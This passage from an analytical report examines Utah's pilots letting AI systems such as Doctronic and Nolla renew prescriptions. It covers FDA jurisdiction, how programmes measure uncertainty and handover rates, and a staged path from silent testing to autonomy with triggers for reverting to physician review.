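Utah can waive only its own rules. Holland & Knight note that federal prescription requirements and the FDA's authority over medical devices still apply, and Doctronic's agreement makes the company responsible for any federal permission it needs. Utah holds that it is regulating professional practice, which is a state matter, and that the FDA keeps its authority over products, though an AI that prescribes is arguably both a product and a form of professional practice.

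A federal exemption for software that advises clinicians would be hard to apply here, because the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 requires that a health professional be able to review the basis for the advice independently. Doctronic's first phase may meet that requirement, but once the AI sends prescriptions directly to pharmacies, there is no such professional. The FDA could therefore change its position as the pilots advance, and a hospital in another state can't assume that the FDA would treat it the same way.

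In its slides for the medical board, Utah raises the idea that the FDA would evaluate an AI's training and the state would then supervise the AI through a "digital residency", like a newly qualified doctor. This is only a hypothesis the state wants to study, but it would restore the independent test before release that the Utah pilots lack.

### Which programmes measured uncertainty

All four programmes hand over some cases, but their published results describe uncertainty only indirectly.

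| Programme | Share of cases the AI would decide | Errors or disagreements among those cases |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | 96.1% | 11% wrong, mostly false alarms |
| ChestLink, Danish study | 8.5% | 7.7% wrong |
| Doctronic, first phase | 72% | 3–9% disagreement |
| Nolla, internal tests | Not reported | Under 4% disagreement |

IDx-DR's figure for unusable photographs measures uncertainty about the image, not the diagnosis. ChestLink is the closest to the selective systems in research papers because its coverage depends on its confidence. The Danish study provides enough data to calculate both coverage and selective risk. The most useful figures from Utah are Doctronic's handover rate and the share of handovers that physicians found too cautious. They show that Doctronic hands over renewals fairly often, but not whether it was less confident in the ones that physicians questioned.

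Nolla's app apparently uses a confidence threshold, but the public accounts give neither the threshold nor the error rate above it. Utah could fix this with little extra work because it already requires monthly reports. It could ask companies to log a confidence figure with every decision and publish how often physicians disagreed at each confidence level. Companies whose systems use fixed rules to decide when to hand over a case could report disagreements for cases that came close to triggering a rule.

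### A staged path and a way back

Together, the programmes suggest a path that a hospital or regulator could follow. The table fills some gaps in the existing rules, particularly on when to go back to an earlier step.

| Stage | Who decides | Condition for moving on | Reason to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent testing | Clinicians, who don't see the AI's output | It meets a preset readiness threshold on local cases | |
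| Full review before action | A clinician approves each decision | Enough reviewed cases for each kind of decision, with serious errors below the limit | Handovers or disagreements rise above a preset level |
| Full review afterwards | The AI, with every case checked within days | The error limit still holds, and staff can reverse mistakes in time | A serious error, or a failure to hand over a dangerous case |
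| Sampled review | The AI, with some cases checked | Long-term outcomes are no worse than under ordinary care | As above, or a change in patients or equipment |
| Autonomy with outcome monitoring | The AI | | As above, or a missed retest |

Neither Utah agreement includes a silent stage. Doctronic went from a comparison on past urgent-care visits to live renewals with full review. Full review protects patients, but disagreements in silent testing are more informative because the physicians decide without seeing the AI's recommendation.

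The largest step is moving from review before action to review afterwards, because the AI's decisions then take effect before anyone checks them. A weekly check is adequate for a cream that may irritate the skin but could come too late for a blood thinner, so a service might review blood thinner renewals within hours or keep them in the second stage permanently.

Sampling 10% of cases is a weak way to find rare errors. If an AI renews 1,000 prescriptions in a month and makes five serious errors, a random 10% sample has about a 59% chance of missing all five. At 5%, the lowest rate in Doctronic's agreement, the chance is about 77%. Reviewers should therefore also check cases where the AI's confidence was only just above the threshold, and follow up patients who later went to hospital or stopped the drug. The random sample is still necessary because only it gives an unbiased error rate and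 can reveal mistakes the AI made with full confidence.

Utah's rules for pulling a pilot back are stronger than its rules for advancing one. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event in a pilot like Nolla's pauses the autonomous pathway and restores full physician review. A pilot that misses a benchmark cannot advance, and the office can end an agreement at any time for any reason. Outside auditors also examine decision logs and stress-test the safeguards.

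These triggers mostly depend on someone noticing harm. A model update or a new group of patients should also trigger a return to silent testing or full review. The hospital needs enough clinicians to take the work back. If it has cut staff because the AI handles 70% of renewals, restoring full review could leave patients without their medicines, and managers would be reluctant to order it.
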